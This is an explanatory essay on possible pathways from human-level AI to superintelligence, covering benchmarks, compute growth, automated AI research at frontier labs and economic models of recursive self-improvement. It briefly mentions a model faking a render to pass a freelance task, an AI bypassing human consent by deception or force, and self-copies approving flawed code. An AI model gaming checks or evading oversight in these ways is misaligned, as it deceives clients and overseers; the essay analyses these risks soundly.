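# From human-level AI to superintelligence: real-world pathways and the human cooperation each would need

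## What separates human-level AI from superintelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system about as capable as an ordinary person at most intellectual tasks. A superintelligence would outperform even large, well-organised groups of experts at nearly everything they do. The idea that one might lead to the other dates back to at least 1965, when the British statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at designing machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". For decades it was mostly philosophers who discussed this, but it has become a practical question now that the largest AI companies aim to build human-level AI. Any route from there to superintelligence depends on laboratories, chip factories, power stations and company boards, and people still run nearly all of these. How far and how fast AI advances therefore depends partly on what people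 decide, pay for, do themselves or tolerate.

### Where the two thresholds lie

In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind study, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) put AGI at roughly the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. This is a low bar in one respect, since the first system to clear it would already be superhuman at many things. Present models read faster and remember more than anyone, but they lack generality. A system reaches AGI mainly by no longer failing at things that ordinary people can do.

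Their bar for artificial superintelligence (ASI) is much higher. A superintelligence would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and it would do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. With 30,000 experts, that means beating 300,000 person-years of work in about a year. Matching individual experts in every field would not be enough. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, does not count either, because it does only one thing.

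People with better tools can do more, so a bar based on human performance keeps moving unless the tools are held fixed, here at 2010. Without a fixed date, a group of experts could, at the extreme, meet any challenge by first building a superintelligence and then handing it the problem. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's better-known definition, from his book *Superintelligence* (2014), requires an intellect that greatly surpasses humans in virtually every domain, but doesn't specify how many humans, how well organised they are or what tools they have.

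Genewein and colleagues also considered a stricter definition, under which a system is superintelligent if adding a large group of people does not change its performance. They did not adopt it, partly because it could wrongly suggest that such a system would not need people. Even if people could add no useful thinking, they would still have to direct the system toward results that people want.

The DeepMind bar is impractical to test directly, because it would require hiring 30,000 experts for a decade as a control group. A superintelligence could therefore exist for some time before anyone could show that it was one. The definition is still useful for thinking about pathways because it specifies how far AI would have to advance, from the level of one median person to that of a whole research field working for ten years. That is a very large step, and it's not obvious that a single improvement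 would be enough.

### Why ability is uneven

Actual systems progress unevenly from one threshold to the other. They are far better than people at some tasks and much worse at others, and a striking example of each appeared in November 2026.

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every logical step. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day using several proof-checkers. Almost nobody can read it. Alpöge's attempt at a version for humans passed 250,000 pages, and *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in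 Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) quotes him calling it an "unreadable travesty of slop". According to *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026), Alpöge steered the search from a simpler setting towards one where two ideas might combine, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

In the same month, the best AI score on the Remote Labor Index, a test of ordinary paid freelance work, was 41.3%. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses 240 projects that professionals had already completed, including product animations, floor plans, data analysis and small games. The average project had taken 29 hours and cost $633, though the medians were 11.5 hours and $200. An AI agent gets the client's brief and files. Three human judges compare its work with the professional's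 and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept it. The score is the percentage of projects that pass.

When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. By July 2026 the best score was 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The 41.3% comes from the benchmark table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, which also lists Claude Opus 5.5 at 21.3% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 20.8%. Some of the rise probably reflects better test conditions. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, note that the first evaluations gave agents one hour and little of the software they needed. By July the agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a second AI to criticise their drafts. But better conditions can't explain all of the rise, since Claude Opus 4.5 scored only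 about 4% after an early round of these upgrades.

One likely reason for the contrast is feedback. As Yates (2026) explains in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, Lean tests whether each step follows from the definitions and earlier results. A model searching for a proof can therefore identify failed attempts with little effort. A floor plan has no such checker. Mazeika and colleagues traced many failures to agents that could not verify their own work, especially when this meant looking at it, listening to it or playing it. Some of the results were crude, such as corrupt files, an eight-second video where the client wanted eight minutes, and a house whose appearance changed from one view to the next.

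Another AI does not reliably catch such mistakes. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and calibrated it on older models. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges passed 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had faked an architectural render with an image generator. To notice this, a judge has to open the 3D model and inspect the geometry. That requires operating professional software, which the AI workers were bad at.

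The time a person needs for a task is also a poor guide to how hard the task is for AI. In coding, AI success tends to fall as that time goes up, but across the index it does not fall at all. As of July, the models could not transcribe music, which a skilled person could do quickly, yet they took only minutes to finish some digital art and programming tasks that would have taken a person hours.

The 41.3% score is measured against specialists, since the freelancers who supplied the work had averaged more than 2,300 paid hours on their platform. A median human would probably score close to zero on a task such as animating a pair of earbuds, so a low score does not by itself show that a system falls short of AGI. A high score could overstate what a system can do, because the index leaves out work with clients and in teams, and Brand and Burnham point out that its tasks come with all the necessary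 information and nothing else. They think that even a very high score would mean people spend more of their time delegating and checking, not that whole jobs had disappeared.

Uneven ability is a bigger obstacle to superintelligence than to AGI. A superintelligent system must outperform humans at virtually all tasks, so when a system reaches that level depends on its weakest abilities. A single step along the way demands less. A system that is excellent at programming but hopeless at floor plans may be good enough for a step that consists of programming.

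### What more computing power gives a digital mind

Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to level off near human ability, at least if one counts groups of AIs. Their main reason is that programs have advantages over brains, and those advantages grow as computers get better.

Speed is the most obvious difference. A language model can read several books in seconds, and faster or more chips let it think more quickly or follow more lines of thought at once. Its working memory can be far larger than a person's, and it can memorise a large part of the internet. Unlike a brain, it can also move to a newer computer.

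Copying probably matters most. Every surgeon takes more than a decade to train. Training an AI specialist may also be slow and expensive, but it only has to happen once. Whoever holds the files can then start a thousand copies, each with everything the original learned, and stop them when the work runs out without losing anything. A record of what one copy did can help train the others, and identical copies can even pool the numerical adjustments through which they learn.

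Brains may have some advantages. Analogue computation could in principle use less energy than digital computation. The computer scientist Neil Lawrence argues that people form deep abstractions because they can communicate so little per second, and that machines without this bottleneck may never need to form them. Training on human writing seems to give models at least some of those abstractions, but it is unclear whether that is enough.

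All these advantages could feed into a *pathway*, meaning a sequence of concrete steps by which AGI could lead to superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues describe four:

1. Scaling: companies train larger models on more data with more computing power, and run more copies of them.
2. Paradigm shifts: researchers discover methods that depart sharply from today's practice of training large neural networks on huge collections of mostly human-made data.
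3. Agent collectives: many AI instances divide up work and share results, and the group achieves what no member could achieve alone.
4. Recursive self-improvement: AI improves the process that produces AI, so that each generation helps to build the next.

These can all happen at once, and progress on one may speed up the others. Only scaling has a track record long enough to extrapolate from.

### Effective compute

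That record is usually expressed in *effective compute*, which is computing power adjusted for gains in the efficiency of algorithms. If a new algorithm reaches the same result with a third of the computation, a company that adopts it is about as well off as if it had tripled its stock of chips. Genewein and colleagues multiply three yearly growth factors:

- Hardware: a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computation each year.
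- Spending: companies spend about 2.5 times as much on computing hardware each year.
- Algorithms: the efficiency of algorithms grows about threefold each year.

The product is 1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25, which they round down to tenfold a year. Ten years at that rate would multiply effective compute by ten billion.

The three numbers are not equally certain. The hardware trend is the most certain, having lasted six decades. The spending trend is about a decade old and will last only as long as investors expect a return. The figure for algorithms is the least certain. The threefold estimate goes back to image recognition, and a more recent one, across many benchmarks, is about sixfold. Small differences in these yearly rates become enormous when they compound over a decade. With sixfold gains in algorithms, the total is 22.5 times a year, which compounds to roughly 33 trillion times. If algorithms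 improve threefold but spending stops growing, the total is 4.5 times a year, which compounds to about 3.4 million times, smaller by a factor of nearly ten million.

Even the pessimistic version would change a lot. Genewein and colleagues calculate that if computing costs fall fourfold a year, an AI workload that costs $1 billion to run today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten.

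Nobody knows how much ability improves with a given increase in effective compute. If each further step in ability takes ten times as much effective compute as the one before, then tenfold growth in effective compute every year yields one step a year, which is steady rather than explosive. If ability instead grows in proportion to effective compute, it also grows tenfold a year. The evidence so far does not settle which of these is closer to the truth beyond the human level.

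### Why the slow part of a job matters

Faster thinking speeds up a project only where thinking is what takes the time. The standard way to calculate the effect is Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who made the argument in 1967 about computers with many processors. If a share *p* of a job runs *s* times faster and the rest runs at the old speed, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

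If AI makes 90% of the work in a 100-day project 50 times faster, those 90 days shrink to 1.8. The other ten days don't change, so the project takes 11.8 days, which is about 8.5 times faster overall. Even infinitely fast AI would make the project only ten times faster. The work that AI didn't speed up now takes about 85% of the schedule, so any further gain has to come mostly from there.

The law assumes that the mix of work stays fixed, so it somewhat underestimates the possible speed-up. If analysis takes almost no time, a laboratory can do much more of it and run fewer, better-chosen experiments. AI may also take over parts of the work that remains slow. If 99% of the job ran 50 times faster, the whole job would run about 34 times faster. The overall speed-up therefore depends heavily on what the slow work consists of and whether anything could replace it.

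### What people supply

The part that remains slow is often *human input*, which comes in four kinds. Consent is permission or toleration, as when a board approves a training run, a regulator grants a licence, or neighbours don't block a data centre. Resources are money, chips, electricity, land and data. Labour is the work people do, from wiring a building to grading an AI's floor plans. Knowledge and judgement are what people know but can't easily write down, including which problems are worth pursuing and which results to trust.

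The Riemann proof needed Alpöge to judge where to look, other mathematicians to check it, and somebody to pay for the computing power used in the search and, presumably, to approve the spending.

AI could take over these inputs in different ways. Whether it can replace human labour and knowledge depends mainly on whether it can do the work as well and as cheaply, although physical labour also requires machines. An AI could earn resources, or its owners could assign them. Consent is different because being able to do a task doesn't give an AI permission to do it. People can hand a decision over to an AI, or it can persuade them. Otherwise, it has to bypass them through deception or force. An AI that could do this would no longer need their consent, but that pathway is very different from one in which people agree.

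A *hard-to-avoid step* is a step whose every known substitute needs something at least as scarce as the thing it replaces. Checking an AI's work can involve both avoidable and hard-to-avoid steps. Expert referees once had to go through a long proof line by line. Lean replaces most of that work with computation, which is far more plentiful than expert referees, so line-by-line refereeing is avoidable. Yates notes that experts still have the smaller task of confirming that the theorem in the code is the intended one. For freelance projects, the known substitute for human judging was an AI judge, but a good AI judge needs the same skill with professional software that the AI workers lacked. That made human judging hard to avoid in July 2026. Because the definition considers only known substitutes, a better AI judge would change that classification.

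It also matters whether a step is hard to avoid because of physics, economics or current practice. Physical limits would still take up time even if everyone agreed to the project and money were unlimited. Signals can't travel faster than light, erasing a bit of information takes a minimum of energy, and an experiment that nobody can simulate accurately enough has to wait for cells to divide. Economic limits come from budgets. A company could physically build a hundred times as many data centres, but somebody has to pay for them and expect a return. The remaining limits come from current practice, which includes laws, contracts, professional rules and habits, such as the requirement that a named person sign off on a decision.

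Physical limits are the firmest, but many are too far off to settle much. Limits on computation are similar. Genewein and colleagues note that even a superintelligence could not play provably perfect chess, because it could not search every possible game, yet programs that only approximate perfect play are already extremely good on modest computers. Economic limits can shift within a few years, particularly if income from AI pays for the next round of construction. Current practice is the hardest to predict, because a company can drop an internal rule quickly, while a law that the public cares about may last for decades. Deliberate slowdown by governments or companies belongs in this last category. Genewein and colleagues list it among the possible bottlenecks on the way to superintelligence, and say that economic and political pressure and races between countries might override it.

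## A company that automates its own research

AI companies already use their models to help build better ones. If the models did all of that work, each generation would build the next, and recursive self-improvement would need little from the company's researchers. No company had reached that point by late 2026, but Anthropic and OpenAI have described in some detail how close they think they are. Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, in June 2026, and OpenAI published its own figures in September and November.

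To develop a new model, researchers choose a question, write code to study it, run experiments and interpret the results. The company then trains a large model using whatever worked, evaluates it and decides whether to release it. At these companies AI now does most of the coding and a growing share of the experiments, while people still make most of the choices at the start and end of the process, such as which question to study and whether to release the model. So the pathway depends on whether AI can learn to make those choices too, or whether a company could manage without them.

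### Writing and checking code

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into the shared software it runs. Before February 2025, when the company launched its coding agent Claude Code, the share was in the low single digits. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, mostly by directing Claude and reviewing the results.

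Favaro and Clark say the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures how much code people produce and not how good it is. Some of the extra output is also work that nobody would have done by hand. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Anthropic would probably never have had someone spend four years on that, so counting it as four years saved would be misleading.

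Staff put the gain lower. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with the model Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls a strong reading of the claim very unlikely. On that reading, AI would be as useful as having every employee do everything four times faster, including thinking and sitting in meetings. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, had already concluded that an earlier Anthropic staff survey provided little evidence, partly because people are bad at estimating how much AI speeds them up.

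Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks reached 76% in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another copy of Claude judged the results, and AI judges can be lenient, as the one for the freelance projects was. Code is easier to check than a floor plan because you can run it, but the 50-point gain is probably more reliable than the 76% figure.

As the volume of code grew, human review before merging became a new bottleneck at Anthropic, much as Amdahl's law would predict. The company now has an automated Claude reviewer read proposed changes as well. In a test on past code, Anthropic found that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs that had got past engineers and caused incidents on its website claude.ai.

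The company could therefore stop human review at any time if it accepted more faults, because the rule that a person must approve each change is its own. A human reviewer's independent opinion is harder to replace. A reviewer that is a copy of the author may miss the same faults, and if a flaw in training led Claude to write subtly harmful code, the same flaw could lead its copies to approve it. Tests and reviewers from a different developer would help, but only with the kinds of failure that somebody thought to look for.

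### Running experiments

Anthropic gives each new Claude model the same code for training a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. The speedup depends heavily on how much waste the starting code contains, so Anthropic can't train its real models 52 times faster. But every model started from the same code, so comparing their results is still useful.

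In that exercise people had fixed the goal and the method of scoring, and a timer showed at once whether a change had helped. A more open-ended project, from April 2026, asked whether a weaker AI can reliably supervise a stronger one. This is a stand-in for the problem people would face if they had to supervise a superintelligence. The score runs from a floor, which is how well the weak supervisor does alone, to a ceiling, which is how well the strong model does when it trains on correct answers:

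share of the gap recovered = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. A group of Claude agents, which proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared findings with each other, recovered 97%. The agents worked for 800 hours in total, about ten times as many as the researchers if the two worked ordinary weeks. The computing power cost about $18,000, or only $22.50 an hour.

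People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. The poor transfer matters because the company benefits only from discoveries that still hold in the large models it sells. Agents that can try hundreds of variations against a fixed score may well find some that work only in the small set-up. To notice this, somebody has to ask whether the score still measures what they care about.

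OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, announced that the company had, by its own measurements, reached its goal of an automated research intern. This is an agent that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

OpenAI published more detailed figures on 18 November in a second report on the subject. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) relays OpenAI's finding that agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help. This is probably consistent with an intern that can do several days' work, because the intern works "under human direction". A researcher who supervises an agent can split up the task, notice when the agent goes wrong and restart it, and this supervision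 still seems to contribute a lot.

Models appear much more capable on benchmarks than in companies' own research. METR's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that a model completes half the time. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours on this measure, and Mythos Preview at least 16. OpenAI's agents succeeded slightly less than half the time on tasks several times shorter. Using a stricter 80% success rate, Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds that task lengths extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times those that OpenAI measured in its own work, and 41 times Google's. Naam concludes that forecasts based on the benchmarks greatly overestimate what AI can do in real research.

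That seems right about agents' present ability, though the gap depends partly on which tasks people choose. Staff may give agents their hardest problems, or problems that depend on knowledge nobody has written down. Agents that fail half the time are still very useful if a failed attempt costs a few dollars and a researcher can spot it quickly. They become much less useful when failures are hard to recognise.

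### Training and evaluating the new model

Training a frontier model occupies many chips for a long time, and much of the human work is keeping the run working properly. AI is already fairly good at this. According to Udinmwen, OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs, although they failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs a trained model. At Anthropic, a routine upgrade once started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computers and very little explanation, and in about two hours it traced the crashes to one obscure debugging setting, work that would normally have taken two to three days.

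Models have also contributed to their own training. Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion* reports that OpenAI credited GPT-5.3-Codex with helping to build itself, and that Google DeepMind said one of its models had made its own training more efficient. The AI did not run the whole process in either case. Clark thought in May that a model might train its successor from start to finish within a year or two, but not in 2026. In *Import AI 455*, Clark (2026) expects this to happen first with smaller models, because frontier models cost far more and depend on the hard work of many people.

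The cost of a large run is another reason for people to keep the decision to start one. A bad experiment on a small model wastes an afternoon, whereas a bad frontier run could waste months of the company's computing power. OpenAI says that people still decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy its systems. An AI could recommend what to do, perhaps better than the executives could decide on their own, but they would still have to approve the spending.

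Evaluation is less automated than training. Each generation of models needs new tests because the old ones become too easy. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), a METR study, included a task in which models had to design such tests. METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The same article reports that METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at this task, and models from a year earlier "clearly below" it. Presumably a test can meet a minimum standard and still not be good enough for a professional to use.

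This weakness affects the rest of the chain. The agents in Anthropic's supervision project could improve their score only because people had given them a good scoring method. If a company cannot tell whether a new model is really better, it doesn't know which of its thousand experiments to build on, and running them faster won't help much.

### Whether research taste is the last human input

*Research taste* is the judgement of which problems and experiments are worth pursuing and which results to trust. Favaro and Clark write that people have an advantage here for now. They also raise the objection to their own evidence that the work people still do may matter most.

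Anthropic has one direct measurement of how well models choose the next step in research. From real sessions in which researchers had worked with Claude on open-ended problems, it picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken a wrong turn. It showed various models only the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. The model's idea was judged better 51% of the time for Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview in April 2026.

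Anthropic had picked these moments because the researcher had made a mistake, so the researcher's choices were easy to improve on. On a separate set of 127 moments at which the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions beat the researcher's choices only about 20% of the time. In research that mixes both kinds of moment, a model with these scores would have the better suggestion more than half the time only if over two-thirds of the researcher's choices were mistakes, which is presumably not true of Anthropic's staff. The rise from 51% to 64% in five months is evidence that the models are improving, but they were still well short of replacing the researchers' judgement.

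In METR's tests, models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America connects this to how companies train them. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and gets a reward for success, works best when a computer can check the answer. It is harder to apply when success is vague or takes a long time to confirm, as when choosing a new research direction.

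Favaro and Clark suggest that taste may be another ability that AI lacks for a while and then acquires, as it did with explaining jokes. A company could also try to do without taste by running far more experiments and keeping whatever works. Whether this is feasible depends on how much computing power each experiment needs. When a test takes minutes on a small model, poor taste matters little because agents can try everything. But when an idea shows its worth only at full scale, each test uses computing power that the company can't spare. Computing power is then at least as scarce as taste, so taste is hard to do without. Anthropic already has more new ideas and projects than it has the capacity to pursue, so choosing well has become more valuable as the other work has become easier.

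Even if AI acquired excellent taste, the company would still need somebody to pay for the chips, permit the training run, and decide what the new model should be good at. Taste seems to be the last human *skill* that the research itself needs, although this is only roughly true until AI can also design good evaluations.

Jason Weston and Jakob Foerster argued in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025) that companies should build AI that does research with people, from the first ideas through to the experiments, rather than try to remove people from the process. They expect this to be both safer and faster than aiming for full autonomy. Anthropic's data give their view some support. The models often did better than the researchers where the researchers had gone wrong, but usually did worse where the researchers had chosen well, so a team that could tell the two situations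 apart would beat either alone.

This advantage may be temporary. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) quotes a professor who expects that once people become the bottleneck, companies "will try to remove the humans, by all means". If a person's judgement improves the result slightly but adds a week to each cycle, a company in a race has an incentive to do without it. Joint improvement would then last only if companies chose it for safety or if somebody required it.

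### If the next step needs a new paradigm

Most progress in AI is incremental. Researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. Claude now does this kind of work well. Favaro and Clark note that ideas as important as the Transformer, the neural-network design behind today's leading models, arrive years apart. If incremental progress is enough to reach superintelligence, a company could automate most of the work of getting there without automating the discovery of such ideas.

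Favaro and Clark describe one possible future in which progress stalls because more computing power and data can't produce the judgement of a great researcher, and only a new architecture would get past this point. They consider a stall unlikely, since none of the abilities they measure has stopped improving so far. That is reasonable evidence about the next year or two. It is weaker evidence that progress will continue all the way to a system that outperforms tens of thousands of experts, because a trend can continue for a long time before it reaches its limit.

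If a new paradigm were necessary, the human inputs would change. Somebody would have to come up with the idea, and a company would have to commit a lot of computing power to it before knowing whether it worked. New methods often start out worse than old ones that thousands of people have spent years refining, so an automated system that keeps whatever currently scores best would tend to discard the new ones. A research director can decide to persist with a method that is behind, though that decision may be wrong.

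AI could help with both parts. Cheap agents can test strange ideas that no researcher would have spent a month on. AI can also contribute real insights, such as the suggestion that Alpöge credits to Claude late in the November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis. A computer could check that proof line by line, but the only convincing test of a new way for machines to learn may be to train a large model with it.

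The company would therefore probably need a big new idea only if current methods stop producing improvements, and nobody knows whether they will. That idea could also come from outside the company. The Transformer's inventors published it, and other companies built on their work. A company that had automated everything except such discoveries might have to wait for a person elsewhere to make one.

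### How much faster the whole company moves

Large gains at single steps may add up to little overall. METR tried to measure the overall effect at Anthropic, where METR staff spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

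The estimate is very uncertain. It comes mainly from a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Different ways of analysing the benchmarks give from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, and including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) mentions two explanations METR offers for the lower number: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

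If the twofold figure is right, AI must be speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. Effective compute grows partly because companies use more computing power, and faster researchers don't change that part directly. Suppose computing power grows 3.75-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency sixfold, so that effective compute grows 22.5-fold. To move twice as fast, a company has to fit two years of growth into one, which is 22.5², or about 506-fold. Computing power still grows only 3.75-fold, so algorithmic efficiency has to grow 135-fold, which would have taken about 2.7 years at the old rate.

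Better algorithms in turn require both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes the two matter equally, so progress depends on the square root of each. To improve algorithms 2.7 times faster with the same chips, a company would then need its researchers to work about 7 (2.7²) times faster. Cotra's range is 4 to 9, which she raises to about 10 because ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic staff informally report a factor of about 12.

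This calculation is sensitive to its assumptions. If researchers' work counted for two-thirds of progress and computing power for one-third, a factor of about 4.4 would be enough, instead of 7. A tenfold speed-up is also hard to reconcile with agents that fail more than half of OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks, even allowing for differences between the companies. Progress on benchmarks may have sped up more than progress on the messier abilities that research depends on, which could explain the discrepancy. The redacted evidence might settle this, but outsiders can't see it. Whether a faster company would keep getting faster depends on how quickly the remaining ideas get harder to find.

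### Whether the company has to release the model

Release is the last step, but the automated loop doesn't technically need it, because a model can help build its successor without having any customers. Anthropic's staff were using Mythos Preview before the company released it, and METR's estimate relies partly on models that the public had not seen. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump at Mythos.

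Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, after inviting 182 people. Eleven of the 25 worked or had worked at frontier AI companies. Seventeen expected companies or governments increasingly to reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. Opinion was more divided among the 20 who clearly addressed whether companies would release models that can do AI research. Ten expected these models to stay internal, four expected public release, and six gave mixed answers. Because the sample was small and ten participants came through personal contacts and recommendations, the reasons they gave are more useful than the percentages.

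The most common reason for secrecy, given in twelve interviews, was that a company helps its competitors by selling its best research model. Ten participants mentioned the shortage of computing power, since a chip that serves a customer can't run an experiment at the same time. One of them suggested that $100,000 of computing power might do work worth $1 million in researchers' salaries. The amounts companies spend on AI for their own staff make this plausible. At OpenAI, the researchers who used coding agents most were running up bills of as much as $23,000 a day, which would come to more than $5 million over 250 working days. Six participants brought up security, including the worry that others could copy a released model's abilities.

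Money was also the main argument for expecting companies to release their models. Ten participants thought companies would have to do so to earn revenue and reassure investors. One of them, a startup founder, thought researchers overrate the chances of secrecy because AI companies "need to raise another $20 billion every year". Seven participants expected governments to intervene if a company kept such a system to itself.

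A company would find it hard to fund its research without either revenue or willing investors, but it can get the money without releasing its best model. It can keep that model private and use it to train smaller, cheaper ones for sale, a process called distillation. One PhD student in the study expected this. Income from the weaker models, or money from investors who trust what they hear about the stronger one, could pay for the next round of research.

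Skipping release would reduce the number of people who have a say. Customers and independent testers can examine a model once it is on sale, and regulators have a product to regulate, but they all depend on what the company tells them while the model stays internal. In August 2026, Anthropic's public risk report put the acceleration from AI at less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version had a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher than two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. METR could make that judgement only because Anthropic had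 given it access.

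## Whether automated research would keep accelerating

METR estimates that AI has made Anthropic twice as fast. A company in that position might be four times as fast a year later, or it might slow down again as its researchers use up the easier ideas. Economists have built models to work out which is more likely, mostly by adapting older models of how research makes whole economies grow.

The simplest case is the *software feedback loop*, which is recursive self-improvement through better algorithms alone, on a fixed stock of chips. AI companies would keep buying chips, but the case is worth studying because it requires so few people to cooperate. A company that already had enough chips could run the loop by itself, without anyone building a factory or connecting a power station, for as long as its owners kept paying for electricity and nobody intervened.

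### The condition for acceleration

Let *A* be the efficiency of the software and *K* the number of chips, and suppose that AI does all the research. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so research effort is *A* × *K*. The growth rate of *A* depends on this effort and on how hard the remaining ideas are to find:

growth rate of *A* = *c* × (*A* × *K*)^λ × *A*^(−β)

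The constant *c* only sets the units. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps, and it is usually below 1 because researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as the software improves. Collecting the powers of *A* gives

growth rate of *A* = *c* × *K*^λ × *A*^(λ − β)

If λ is larger than β, every improvement in the software raises the growth rate, so progress accelerates. If λ is smaller, the growth rate falls as the software improves. If they are equal, growth is exponential at a steady rate.

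Each doubling of *A* multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ − β), so the next doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, each doubling takes about 0.87 times as long as the last. With the values swapped, it takes about 1.15 times as long. These differences look small, but they compound. If the first doubling takes six months, the next nine go as follows:

| λ | β | Each doubling, relative to the last | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
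|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.87 times as long | 1.7 months | 35 months |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | equally long | 6 months | 60 months |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.15 times as long | 21 months | 121 months |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient. In the top row, the time per doubling shrinks so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into about 46 months. Growth of this kind is called *hyperbolic*, and the moment when the equation reaches infinity is called a *singularity*. Nothing real becomes infinite, so the equation must stop being accurate before then.

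Doubling the number of chips, *K*, makes progress about 1.5 times faster when λ is 0.6, but it doesn't affect the condition, so it can't turn a slowing loop into an accelerating one.

### How quickly ideas get harder to find

In most fields, β seems to be above zero. The best-known evidence comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. They found that sustaining Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

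This is weaker evidence against an intelligence explosion than it seems. An 18-fold increase is a little over four doublings. Transistor density doubled about 20 times over the same four decades, so each doubling of research effort yielded nearly five doublings of density. If chips had done the research themselves, and research effort had grown in step with density, the model above would predict a dramatic acceleration. But people did the research, and denser chips don't increase the number of people, so companies had to keep hiring.

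This ratio, the number of times a technology improves twofold for each doubling of research effort, is often called the return to research. In the model it equals λ/β, so the loop accelerates if the return is above 1. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson explain it with a toy example in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and after two papers the software is efficient enough to run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months, so progress slows. If it takes three papers, they need a month and a half, so progress speeds up. Ideas get harder to find in both versions, but progress slows only if the number of papers per doubling grows more than twofold each time.

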